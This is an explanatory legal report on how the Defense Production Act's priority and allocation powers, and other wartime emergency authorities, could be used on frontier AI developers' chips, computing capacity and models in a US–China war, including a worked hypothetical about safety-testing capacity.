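# The Defense Production Act and emergency powers over AI developers in a US–China war

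## The Defense Production Act from the Korean War to the AI industry

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a United States federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The president can require companies to fill government orders before others, decide who gets scarce goods and services, pay firms to build new capacity, and make them hand over information. Congress wrote the Act for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for missiles, hurricane repairs, ventilators, baby formula and, in 2023, artificial intelligence.

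People disagree about whether a president who used the Defense Production Act or other emergency powers on AI developers in a war with China would displace safety rules or impose them. The companies most at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules are legal duties that apply to them outside military procurement, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and undergoing audits. Some people expect wartime orders to displace these duties, because a company working to a military deadline may have neither the time nor the legal freedom to fulfil them. Others expect orders to impose safety rules, because an order can carry conditions and the government has already used the Act to find out about safety tests. A third group thinks the Act is a poor tool for either purpose and wants Congress to write the rules directly. Much of the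 disagreement stems from the wording of the Act, which Congress has amended for three quarters of a century and must keep renewing.

### What Congress passed in 1950, and what it let go

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, so that the Truman administration could meet the war's industrial and economic demands. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Congressional Research Service analyst Levin (2025) traces many of the Act's provisions to Second World War laws, particularly the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The 1942 act had let the president allocate scarce materials on whatever conditions he thought necessary, and Congress kept that provision almost intact in 1950.

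The original Act had seven titles. Together they made up a kit for running a war economy.

| Title | Subject | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | Survives, subject to renewal |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | Survives, subject to renewal |
| IV | Price and wage stabilization | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
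| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| VII | General provisions | Survives, partly permanent |

Some of the powers that the Act lost in 1953 would be useful to a president dealing with an AI company. Without Title II, the Act contains no general power to take property, so a president who wanted to seize a data center or a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) would need some other law. The Act also provides no way to keep a developer's researchers working if they object to military work, because Title V is gone and Title I expressly excludes employment contracts. This gap matters because the industry depends on a few thousand scarce specialists.

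The Act's economic character is also why Congress assigned its oversight to the banking committees. Their successors, the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, still oversee it. A dispute over how the Act applies to military AI therefore goes to legislators who spend most of their time on banks and housing.

### What the surviving titles do

Title I contains the act's compulsory powers. Section 101(a) lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform it ahead of any other. This requirement is called a priority order, or rated order. The section also lets him issue allocation orders, which divide materials, services and facilities among users in the manner and on the conditions he thinks fit.

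The priority power covers any "person" the president finds capable of doing the work, and the Act defines "person" to include corporations and state and local governments. The power also covers contracts between private firms, such as a prime contractor and its supplier. Agencies mostly use it through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. An official puts a priority rating and a delivery date on a purchase order, and the supplier must schedule it ahead of unrated work, though the regulations let a company refuse on some practical grounds.

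Title III lets the president support businesses in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia by making or guaranteeing loans, committing to purchases, paying subsidies, and installing equipment in private factories. Before spending, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the chosen form of aid is the most cost-effective and practical one. If the actions under a single determination would exceed $50 million, he also needs prior authorization from Congress. He can waive these requirements during a national emergency, which he can declare himself. The Defense Department, the heaviest user of Title III, has recently used it to fund microelectronics and graphite, among other things.

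Title VII contains the Act's definitions, its expiry clause and several further powers. One lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. The Commerce Department normally uses this power to survey industrial sectors and find out where American manufacturing is weakening. Another lets the government train a volunteer reserve of industry executives and appoint them to federal posts in an emergency.

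Section 708, also in Title VII, provides for voluntary agreements, in which the government brings competitors together to plan for a defense need. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, an agreement takes effect only after the Attorney General consults the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and finds that the agreement is necessary for a national-defense objective and that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve it. Meetings are public unless defense or confidentiality requires otherwise. Companies that follow the terms have a defense against antitrust suits and, as Levin adds, against some contract claims. No court has published a decision on how far this protection extends, so a firm that relied on it would be taking some legal risk.

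### How "national defense" grew

All of these powers depend on the term "national defense", so its definition determines the Act's scope. The current definition covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law.

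Congress broadened the Act's already loose definition of "national defense" in stages. In 1950 it defined the term mainly by institution, covering the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other department "directly or indirectly concerned" with defense, plus military aid to allies. In 1980 Congress designated energy as a strategic and critical material under Title I, and by 1992 the definition itself included energy production. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a Senate bill, S. 3600, that would add housing.

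The Act's definition of "national defense" does not mention computing or AI, but an order for models or computing capacity that the armed forces need would easily fit it as military production or something directly related. A safety requirement for civilian users would be harder to justify. The government would have to present it as a matter of homeland security or of protecting critical infrastructure, for example because a model can help attackers break into power grids. The amendments of 2003 and 2009 made that argument much stronger than it would have been in 1950.

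### Seven decades of use, mostly without a declared war

A president does not need a declaration of war to use the Act. Section 101(a) requires only that he consider his action necessary or appropriate for national defense, and Congress passed the law for the Korean War, which it never declared. War with China would thus add rather little to the president's formal powers under the Act, but it would make him more willing to use them, and would probably make companies and judges more willing to go along.

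The government used the Defense Production Act's powers often from 1950 to 1953 and much less afterwards. Levin found no apparent use of Title III between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. The Defense Department reported four active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Congress put about $952 million into the fund that pays for these projects over fiscal years 2010 to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion over the next six.

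Title I has been used more for military purposes, but its use has also spread to civilian emergencies. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months for housing and electrical repairs. In April 2020, the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators. The Biden administration invoked it in 2022 during an infant formula shortage.

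The Trump administration used the Act repeatedly in 2026, amid a war with Iran. In June the president invoked the voluntary-agreement section so that munitions makers could work together on bottlenecks, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. The fighting had depleted stocks of long-range missiles that the United States might need against China. He has also used this section for nuclear energy. On 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, he determined that petroleum production and refining are essential to national defense, which allows federal funding for pipelines and fuel storage. The same day, Roll Call published *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), a headline that suggests how people in Washington saw the spending.

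Critics argue that the Defense Production Act has drifted from its wartime purpose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to subsidize the industries they favour. This criticism is hard to dismiss for Title III, which Biden used for clean energy and Trump for oil, each in the name of national defense. It applies less well to Title I, where, according to Levin, most uses are still for defense purposes. The difference matters for predicting what a president would do to AI companies, because the broad reading of "national defense" developed largely through subsidies. Few recipients have any reason to challenge a subsidy in court, but a company compelled to act under the law may have one.

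### Who gives the orders

The president rarely exercises these powers personally. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates most of them to the heads of departments, and according to Levin, those delegations were still in place in June 2025. For Title I, the order divides the economy among six secretaries. Agriculture has food, Energy has all forms of energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has only water, and Commerce has everything else.

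The Commerce Department would have authority over almost all of AI, including the accelerators on which developers train and run their models, the data centers, and the models themselves. The Energy Department has authority over the electricity. But Commerce cannot decide on its own what national defense requires. Under the same order, Title I may support only programs that one of three officials has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defense: the Secretary of Defense for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other programs, including civil defense.

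Which department starts an order would depend on the order's purpose. A demand that a developer serve the military first would begin with a Pentagon finding. An order meant to protect the public from a dangerous model would more likely begin at Homeland Security, which has less influence in a war cabinet. A president could quickly change this arrangement, since the authority is delegated by executive order.

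Commerce also has the power to collect information. Only the president can make the findings required for Title III funding, because Congress has forbidden him to delegate that power.

No strong central office coordinates how agencies use the Defense Production Act. Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee in 2009 to do this and told the president to appoint an executive director, but no president did. In 2014 Congress dropped the requirement and limited the committee to Title I.

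### A law that keeps running out

Most of the Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. For a long time, renewal was close to routine. A 2018 law extended the Act for about seven years, to 30 September 2025.

The Act then expired as the government shut down, and it remained lapsed until the president signed a funding law on 12 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). That law restored the Act only until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act extended it to 30 September 2026.

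The third short extension came in a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. Section 2004, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, moves the expiry date in section 717(a) of the Defense Production Act from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in that Act. The Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 and the House then cleared it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump signed it on 2 September.

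As of 3 December 2026 Congress had not passed a successor. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan, that some Democrats wanted any deal to restrict money for the Iran war, and that the White House had suggested another stopgap to 31 March. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that the defense authorization bill, which could also carry an extension, was still pending on 3 December. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would change the Act's substance, but the immediate danger is that the Act could expire before Congress extends it.

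Four provisions survive whatever happens on 11 December:

- Section 104 bars wage and price controls unless Congress has authorized them beforehand. It also bars the government from compelling a private person to help produce chemical or biological weapons.
- Section 707 is the liability shield. It gives a company limited immunity for what it does to comply with rules and orders under the Act.
- Section 708 authorizes voluntary agreements.
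- Section 721 lets the president, with an interagency committee on foreign investment, review and block certain corporate acquisitions.

If the Act lapsed again, the government would lose its powers under the Act to compel priority, to allocate and to demand information. It could still invite AI companies to cooperate, with some protection from antitrust suits, but it could not use the Act to order them to do anything.

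The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that includes all the fighting of the Gulf War, so Congress could let it lapse during another war. Congress later renewed it with retroactive effect. In a war with China a gap would probably be short, but retroactive renewal is of limited use to an official who needs a reluctant company to accept an order immediately.

### The Act's contacts with AI

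- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that uses the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government.
- January 2024: AI companies are about to start reporting their safety tests, according to Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his administration later drops the duty to share test results, as América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto* recounts.
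- February 2026: The Pentagon threatens to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over its limits on military use, the subject of Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.
- 27 February 2026: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Secretary moves to label the company a supply-chain risk, a step under other laws that Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe.

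## How priority and allocation orders would work on chips, computing capacity and models

Title I's compulsory powers over an AI company all come from section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511). Congress wrote that section with goods like steel and tanks in mind. A dispute over an AI order would probably depend on the meaning of single words in its short main sentence.

### The text of section 101

Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president put defense contracts ahead of others, require capable companies to accept them to ensure that priority, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary.

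The government's power to compel a company to accept orders is open to some doubt. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) notes that the phrase "performance under contracts or orders" suggests existing contracts, while the later words about acceptance suggest new ones. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that federal emergency officials seem to favour the broader reading and extend it to products that a company does not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress should say so clearly if it intends this. The doubt matters much more for a developer that has turned down military work than for one that already sells its models to the government.

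Nobody has tested how much the word "conditions" covers. Baker calls the allocation language "broad, if not breathtaking" and advises officials to seek an interpretation from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions guide the executive branch. Until 1991 the president could allocate only "materials and facilities" under this subsection. Congress then added services, which matters for AI because services are most of what developers and cloud companies sell.

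The main limit is in subsection (b), which bars the president from using these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating normal civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Congress added this limit in 1952 and tightened it in 1953, when it ended most of the government's authority over civilian markets.

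The statute requires the findings only for orders that control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats them as a condition for any use of Title I. A priority order for one block of computing capacity needs no finding, because it takes that block out of the civilian market without controlling how companies distribute the rest. Subsection (a) lists services and facilities alongside materials, but the limit covers only a "material", so a government lawyer could argue that the president may ration cloud computing without any finding. A cloud company would answer that rationing cloud computing is in effect rationing chips, and that Congress cannot have meant the limit to be so easy to avoid.

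A president could make the findings quickly. In March 2020 President Trump found, in a single sentence of Executive Order 13909, that the health and medical resources needed to respond to Covid-19 met both tests, and he let the health secretary identify more items later. A wartime president could make a similar finding about computing resources.

H.R. 7688, the bill that would change the Act's substance, would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. In a war with China, the president could meet the bill's requirement by signing a national emergency declaration, so the bill would limit Title I orders mainly in peacetime.

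Subsection (c) gives the president a separate power over energy, which requires its own findings. The government used it to direct energy sales during the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, and Baker suggests that officials might use it to route electricity to server farms. They would have to explain how this served the subsection's stated purpose, to "maximize domestic energy supplies". A 1975 energy law preserves the original version of subsection (c) even if the rest of the Act expires, so some authority over energy supplies would remain after a lapse, along with the four permanent provisions.

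### Whether computing is a material, a service or a facility

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) added definitions of "materials," "services" and "facilities" to the Commerce Department's regulations. Because Title I covers all three, the classification rarely determines whether the government can issue an order. It more often determines whether the president must make the findings in section 101(b), and it affects a company's grounds for refusing an order.

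Priority and allocation orders would apply most clearly to accelerators, because "materials" include components and products. The regulation's example of a rated purchase is an order for semiconductors to go into a navigation system.

Cloud capacity fits two of the definitions. A data center is a building, and "facilities" include buildings and services relating to their use. Renting out computing time is also a "service", which the regulation defines to include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, production or use of an industrial resource. The network links to the data center may not be covered, because Commerce's rules do not apply to communications services under Executive Order 13618, a 2012 order on emergency communications. An official who wanted priority on both the machines and the lines might therefore need two legal instruments.

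Most businesses use frontier models by sending queries to a model on the developer's machines, and this kind of access is a service. A copy of the model's weights is harder to classify. The government could call it a "product", and therefore a material. It could also rely on the part of the definition of materials that covers technical information "ancillary to the use" of materials, though it is more natural to describe the chips as ancillary to the weights than the weights as ancillary to the chips.

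A model also differs from a chip in that one customer's use does not leave less of it for others. The computing capacity it runs on is scarce, so an order that divides up access to a model mostly allocates accelerators, unless the government wants to stop other people from using the model at all.

### A priority order, step by step

The detailed rules are in Part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade rules, has the priority provisions as they stood in May 2025. Commerce changed Part 700 again in July 2026, according to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code.

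After one of the three responsible secretaries approves a program, an official can rate a purchase order for it DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders as well. The Defense Department uses DO ratings on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker. A DX rating needs the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. Commerce can also issue a directive that takes precedence over both kinds of order.

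The order must carry a signature, a statement that it is a rated order for national defense, and a delivery date. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. If the Pentagon makes purchases under a standing contract, each purchase needs its own delivery date, and its rating takes effect the day the supplier receives it. A blanket agreement for access to a model would therefore not reserve any capacity by itself.

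A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. An emergency preparedness order can shorten the deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and to six hours if it has already occurred. A cyberattack that shut down American power grids might count as such a hazard.

Acceptance is the default. A supplier must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, but it then has to offer the earliest date it can manage, and a clash with unrated work is no excuse. It may also refuse on any of five grounds, provided that it does not discriminate among customers:

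- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes or acquires the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply when the buyer is the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related laws.

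These grounds for refusing an order apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If a developer relied on one to refuse a Pentagon order, Commerce could still direct it to accept.

The own-use ground for refusing an order matters more to frontier developers than to most manufacturers. A developer that trains models on its own accelerators and has never rented them out could refuse an order for raw computing time. If it has sold computing time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. Cloud companies can't use this ground because they sell computing time as their business.

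Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the simplest use of the priority power on a model, in which the government gets the same product as everyone else, but first. He regards this authority as well established, and agencies already use it to buy software. The first ground on the list gives a developer some basis for keeping its regular usage terms in such a sale. It is much harder to say whether an order could also require the developer to change the model.

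Once a supplier has accepted a rated order, it must schedule its work to meet the delivery date. It has to delay other customers' orders only if it cannot fill them all on time. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it does not have to charge less.

The rating then passes down the supply chain. A company with a rated order must place rated orders with its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, and they must do the same with theirs. Orders below $125,000 don't need a rating if they would arrive on time without one. An AI developer could therefore lose computing capacity to a rated order even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon. Suppose two developers rent accelerators from the same cloud company, and one receives a rated order that requires more capacity than it already rents. That developer must place a rated order with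 the cloud company for the extra capacity, and the cloud company may have to take it from the other developer.

Two rules limit the spread of ratings. A company may not use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than necessary. It also needs specific permission to use a rating to expand a plant or buy production equipment, unless the purchase is for a construction project with its own rated order. So a developer could use its rating fairly freely to rent existing accelerators, but would usually have to ask the government for another rating to build a new data center.

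Willfully disobeying an order is a crime under section 103 of the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Commerce removed these figures from its regulation in 2024 and now refers readers to the Act. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would matter more to its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

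### What an allocation order adds

Unlike a priority order, which starts with a purchase, an allocation order can change how a company divides its capacity before anyone has bought anything. The Commerce Department set the current procedures in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), and the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* gives them as of July 2026.

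Commerce may issue allocation orders only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply, or when relying on them would cause "a severe and prolonged disruption" to normal economic activity. It must first write a plan that includes the finding that the program serves national defense, the reason for the shortage, the aim of the order, the suppliers covered and the share of capacity for each purpose. The plan must also include an assessment of the effect on the civilian market and any steps to soften it. Before Commerce can control the general civilian distribution of a material, the secretary must make the two findings from subsection (b) in writing and the president must approve them.

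Commerce can then issue three types of order:

| Type | What it requires | How Commerce might use it on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that have yet to arrive | A cloud company holds back a fifth of its accelerators for the armed forces |
| Directive | Take, or refrain from, specified actions | A developer stops a commercial training run and moves the machines to defense work |
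| Allotment | Keep within a maximum quantity for a specified use | A developer receives a quarterly limit on accelerators for an approved defense project |

Every allocation order needs a start date and an end date. A company that cannot comply in full must tell Commerce and do as much as it can. Allocation is the stronger power largely because the five grounds for refusing a rated order do not apply. For example, a developer could not refuse on the ground that its training cluster was for its own use only.

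Two policy rules would still limit how Commerce used allocation orders. The orders may not ration materials or services at the retail level. Commerce could probably cap the number of accelerators a developer devotes to its consumer chatbot, but it should not decide which subscribers can use the chatbot. Commerce must also distribute the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took half of one developer's capacity while its rivals kept all of theirs would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A developer could cite the rule if it suspected the government of using allocation as a punishment.

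### Why presidents have rarely allocated since Korea

In 2021, Baker found no apparent use of the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from designating civilian aircraft for the military to call on in an emergency. This is partly because Commerce must first show that priority orders will not be enough, and they usually are. For example, a defense contractor that needs titanium before an airline gets it can pass its priority rating on to its supplier. The civilian-market findings are also a hurdle, because a president who makes them must announce that ordinary buyers face a shortage.

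Baker also suggests that presidents and their advisers hesitate to use the allocation power because its text is so broad that nobody knows where its limits are. They can get much of what they want without it. During the pandemic, the Biden administration steered vaccine supplies through consultation and priority contracts, which Baker calls "soft" allocation. Rozenshtein counts the Trump and Biden administrations' redirection of medical supplies, vaccines and test kits as a use of the broader Title I powers. He and Baker therefore disagree slightly about how little the allocation power has been used, but neither thinks its limits are clear.

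President Trump has since used the power openly. On 30 July 2026 he determined under section 101 that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to the national defense, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reports. Commerce published an allocation order a week later. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026), the order runs from 27 August 2026 to 27 August 2027 and requires American sellers of tungsten scrap and "black mass" (shredded battery waste) to allocate all their monthly sales to buyers in the United States. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that sellers can apply for exceptions and that Commerce asked for comments on whether to add other materials.

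Although scrap metal is very different from computing, the order weakens the argument that allocation is obsolete and suggests how fast the government could act on accelerators. Commerce published the rule seven days after the presidential finding, and the sales requirement took effect three weeks later. The order also distinguished between buyers by nationality. A similar order could require American cloud companies to sell computing time only to American customers, and the government would not have to rank those customers by importance.

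### The Korean War's rationing plan as a model for accelerators

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the shortage would be much worse if fighting closed its ports or destroyed its factories. Priority ratings determine which orders are filled first, but not how many the supply can fill. Once rated orders exceed the supply, a rating does little to help a buyer get chips.

During the Second World War, American officials issued priority ratings for more metal than was available. They responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminum. Almost every factory needed at least one of these metals, so the government could steer most of American manufacturing without giving orders about each product. The government revived the plan in July 1951 for the Korean War, under the National Production Authority, an agency in the Commerce Department.

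Under the plan, military and civilian agencies estimated how much of each metal their programs would need each quarter. Central officials compared the total with the expected supply and cut the claims to fit. Each agency then divided its share among its main contractors, who passed portions on to their subcontractors. A manufacturer with an allotment could order up to that quantity, and the mill had to honour the order.

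The government could allot accelerators as it did the three metals in 1951. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and power grid operators would submit claims, and some agency would have to do so for civilian research and business. Commerce would estimate the coming quarter's supply from stocks and from factories outside Taiwan, then issue allotments. This plan would be easier to run than the original in one respect, because a few cloud companies and developers hold a large share of the accelerators, whereas the metals had thousands of users.

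In other respects it would be harder. Wartime planners were dividing a continuing supply of steel, which factories used up, whereas accelerators last for years. If imports stopped, most of the capacity would be in machines already running in data centers. The government would have to ration time on those machines, many of which belong to companies that bought them for their own use. That requires a set-aside or a directive to the owners as well as allotments of new chips. Accelerators are also less interchangeable than copper. Training a large model takes thousands of them in one place on fast connections, so 30,000 spread across twenty buildings cannot do the work of 30,000 in one.

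Title I orders cannot create chips, and American rated orders do not bind foreign factories. However, the Pentagon has arrangements with some allied governments to help speed up each other's defense orders. Commerce's 2024 rule added Japan, South Korea and Singapore, among others, to the list of partners. South Korea matters most here because its companies make much of the memory that accelerators need. These arrangements might secure parts, but they could not replace Taiwan's factories.

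### An invented case: 100,000 accelerators

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer owns 100,000 accelerators. It uses 60,000 to train new models, 35,000 to serve customers and 5,000 to test its models for dangerous abilities and other safety problems. The accelerators are all of the same kind and all in use, and the developer can move any of them to any task. It has served customers at about this level for two years.

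Suppose first that the Pentagon places a DO order for access to the developer's existing model, and that filling it will take 30,000 accelerators. The developer must accept. It already sells this service, so it cannot claim that it does not supply it, and it cannot use the own-use ground because the order needs fewer accelerators than the 35,000 it devotes to paying customers. If the Pentagon had instead ordered 30,000 bare accelerators to train a model of its own, the developer could have refused, because it sells access to models, not raw computing time. Commerce would then have had to decide whether to override the refusal.

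The order does not specify where the 30,000 accelerators come from, so the developer's managers choose. The rules rank the Pentagon above unrated customers but do not rank a company's internal work, which leaves training and testing unprotected. If the managers take all 30,000 from customers, only 5,000 remain for paying customers. If they take all 30,000 from training, the next model is delayed. They could also free 5,000 by ending safety testing and take the other 25,000 from training, which would not affect customers.

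The developer's legal exposure would push it toward some of these choices. Customers have contracts and could sue. The Act's liability shield should protect the developer from contract claims if it cuts customers off to fill the order, but a customer might argue that the developer could have slowed its training instead, so the loss came from a business decision rather than compliance. Nobody outside the company has a contract for the 5,000 testing machines, so cutting them would bring no immediate complaint. The developer would be tempted to do so unless some other law requires the tests.

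Suppose instead that Commerce issues an allocation order that gives defense half of all capacity, and treats rival developers the same way. The developer must find 50,000 accelerators, more than all its customers use, so it has to cut training whatever its managers prefer. The table shows how the same orders could produce very different results.

| Order and division of the loss | Defense | Training | Customers | Safety testing |
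|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any order | 0 | 60,000 | 35,000 | 5,000 |
| Priority order, loss falls on customers | 30,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Priority order, loss falls on training | 30,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 5,000 |
| Priority order, testing ends and training loses the rest | 30,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Allocation order, every use loses half | 50,000 | 30,000 | 17,500 | 2,500 |
| Allocation order, developer spares its customers | 50,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
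| Allocation order that reserves 5,000 for testing, others cut in proportion | 50,000 | about 28,400 | about 16,600 | 5,000 |

The wording of the allocation order would also determine whether accelerators reserved for defense were used while they waited for defense work. If Commerce wrote the order as a set-aside, the developer would have to reserve 50,000 accelerators for rated orders that might not have arrived. If the Pentagon needed only 30,000 in the first month, the other 20,000 could sit idle while civilian users went without. Commerce could let the developer use the reserved accelerators until the Pentagon called for them, but it would have to write that permission into the order.

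Testing is certain to keep its 5,000 accelerators only in the last row, where the order reserves them. Commerce could add that reservation in one line, because the statute lets the president attach conditions to an allocation. A priority order could give narrower protection if the Pentagon made safety tests part of what it buys, since the tests would then share the contract's rating. That would protect tests of the military's version of the model but add no protection for tests for civilian users.

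Even the full 5,000 machines might not be enough if the armed forces used the model for new purposes, such as choosing targets or defending networks, because the developer would have more to test than before the war. The written plan that Commerce must prepare before any allocation is the obvious place to address this, since it must cover the effects on the civilian market and any steps to reduce them. However, the rules do not require officials to consider safety testing in the plan.

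## Other powers over AI developers in a war with China

In a war, the president would have other sources of authority over AI developers besides the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, a 2014 survey, lists more than 250 standby powers, which become available only in a war or an emergency. Most concern matters such as officers' promotions and soldiers' leave. A handful could apply to a frontier AI developer, and they do not depend on Congress renewing the Act by 11 December. Some of these also allow the government to seize property, a power the Act lost in 1953.

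### What makes each power available

Some powers need only a finding by the president. These include powers under Title I of the Defense Production Act and section 18 of the Selective Service Act, a 1948 law mainly about the draft that also lets the government place compulsory orders with industry.

Other powers, including those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, require the president to declare a national emergency. He can do this without Congress's approval, but he must name the statutes he intends to use, publish the list and report to Congress. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution.

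Other powers are available only during war or, in some cases, when war threatens. They come from the Trading with the Enemy Act, the part of section 606 on wire communications, and an industrial mobilization statute in Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. The executive branch initially decides whether a war exists, so a company that disagreed would have to persuade a court.

Very few powers require Congress to declare war, but a declaration would settle any dispute over whether the state-of-war powers apply. An authorization for the use of military force, which Congress has passed instead in recent decades, does not by itself activate any of the standby powers. After 2001, however, the government argued, with mixed success, that one such authorization implied powers of detention and surveillance that other statutes seemed to forbid. A president at war with China could make a similar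 argument about AI companies, though running a private business is much further from the battlefield than detaining a captured fighter.

### Why a war over Taiwan might be fought without a declaration

Congress last declared war on 5 June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. American forces have since fought in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan without a declaration. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end hostilities after 60 to 90 days unless Congress approves them, and an authorization for the use of force counts as approval. Congress might therefore vote on a war over Taiwan without declaring it.

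The traditional wording of a declaration of war is another obstacle. All eight declarations of the twentieth century direct the president to use the entire armed forces and pledge "all of the resources of the country" to ending the conflict successfully. A president who hoped to confine a war with a nuclear power to the waters around Taiwan would have good reason to avoid that language. He might ask for a declaration if China opened the war by attacking Guam or Hawaii, because twentieth-century presidents always justified their requests by citing attacks on American territory or threats to American rights.

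If Congress did not declare war, the president would lack few powers that matter to an AI company. He could not use the rule that allows 15 days of intelligence surveillance and searches without a court order after a declaration of war. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not use its wartime power to order a reactor to keep running, perhaps one that a data center depended on, unless Congress itself declared a national emergency. The Alien Enemy Act, which covers citizens of a hostile country, would apply only if the president could point to an actual or threatened invasion or "predatory incursion" against American territory.

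Narrow readings of the word "war" in other statutes could limit the president's powers more. One court held that the Gulf War of 1990–91 did not count as a war under a law that gives prosecutors extra time when the United States "is at war", even though Congress had authorized the fighting. Courts also refused to let the military try civilian contractors "in time of war" unless Congress had declared one. Congress later amended both laws, but it has not amended every statute that uses the word, and a company that faced seizure would cite those decisions.

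### Powers over foreign dealings

Until 1977 the Trading with the Enemy Act, which dates from the First World War, applied in both wartime and national emergencies. Congress then confined it to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports that IEEPA was the sole or main authority in 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

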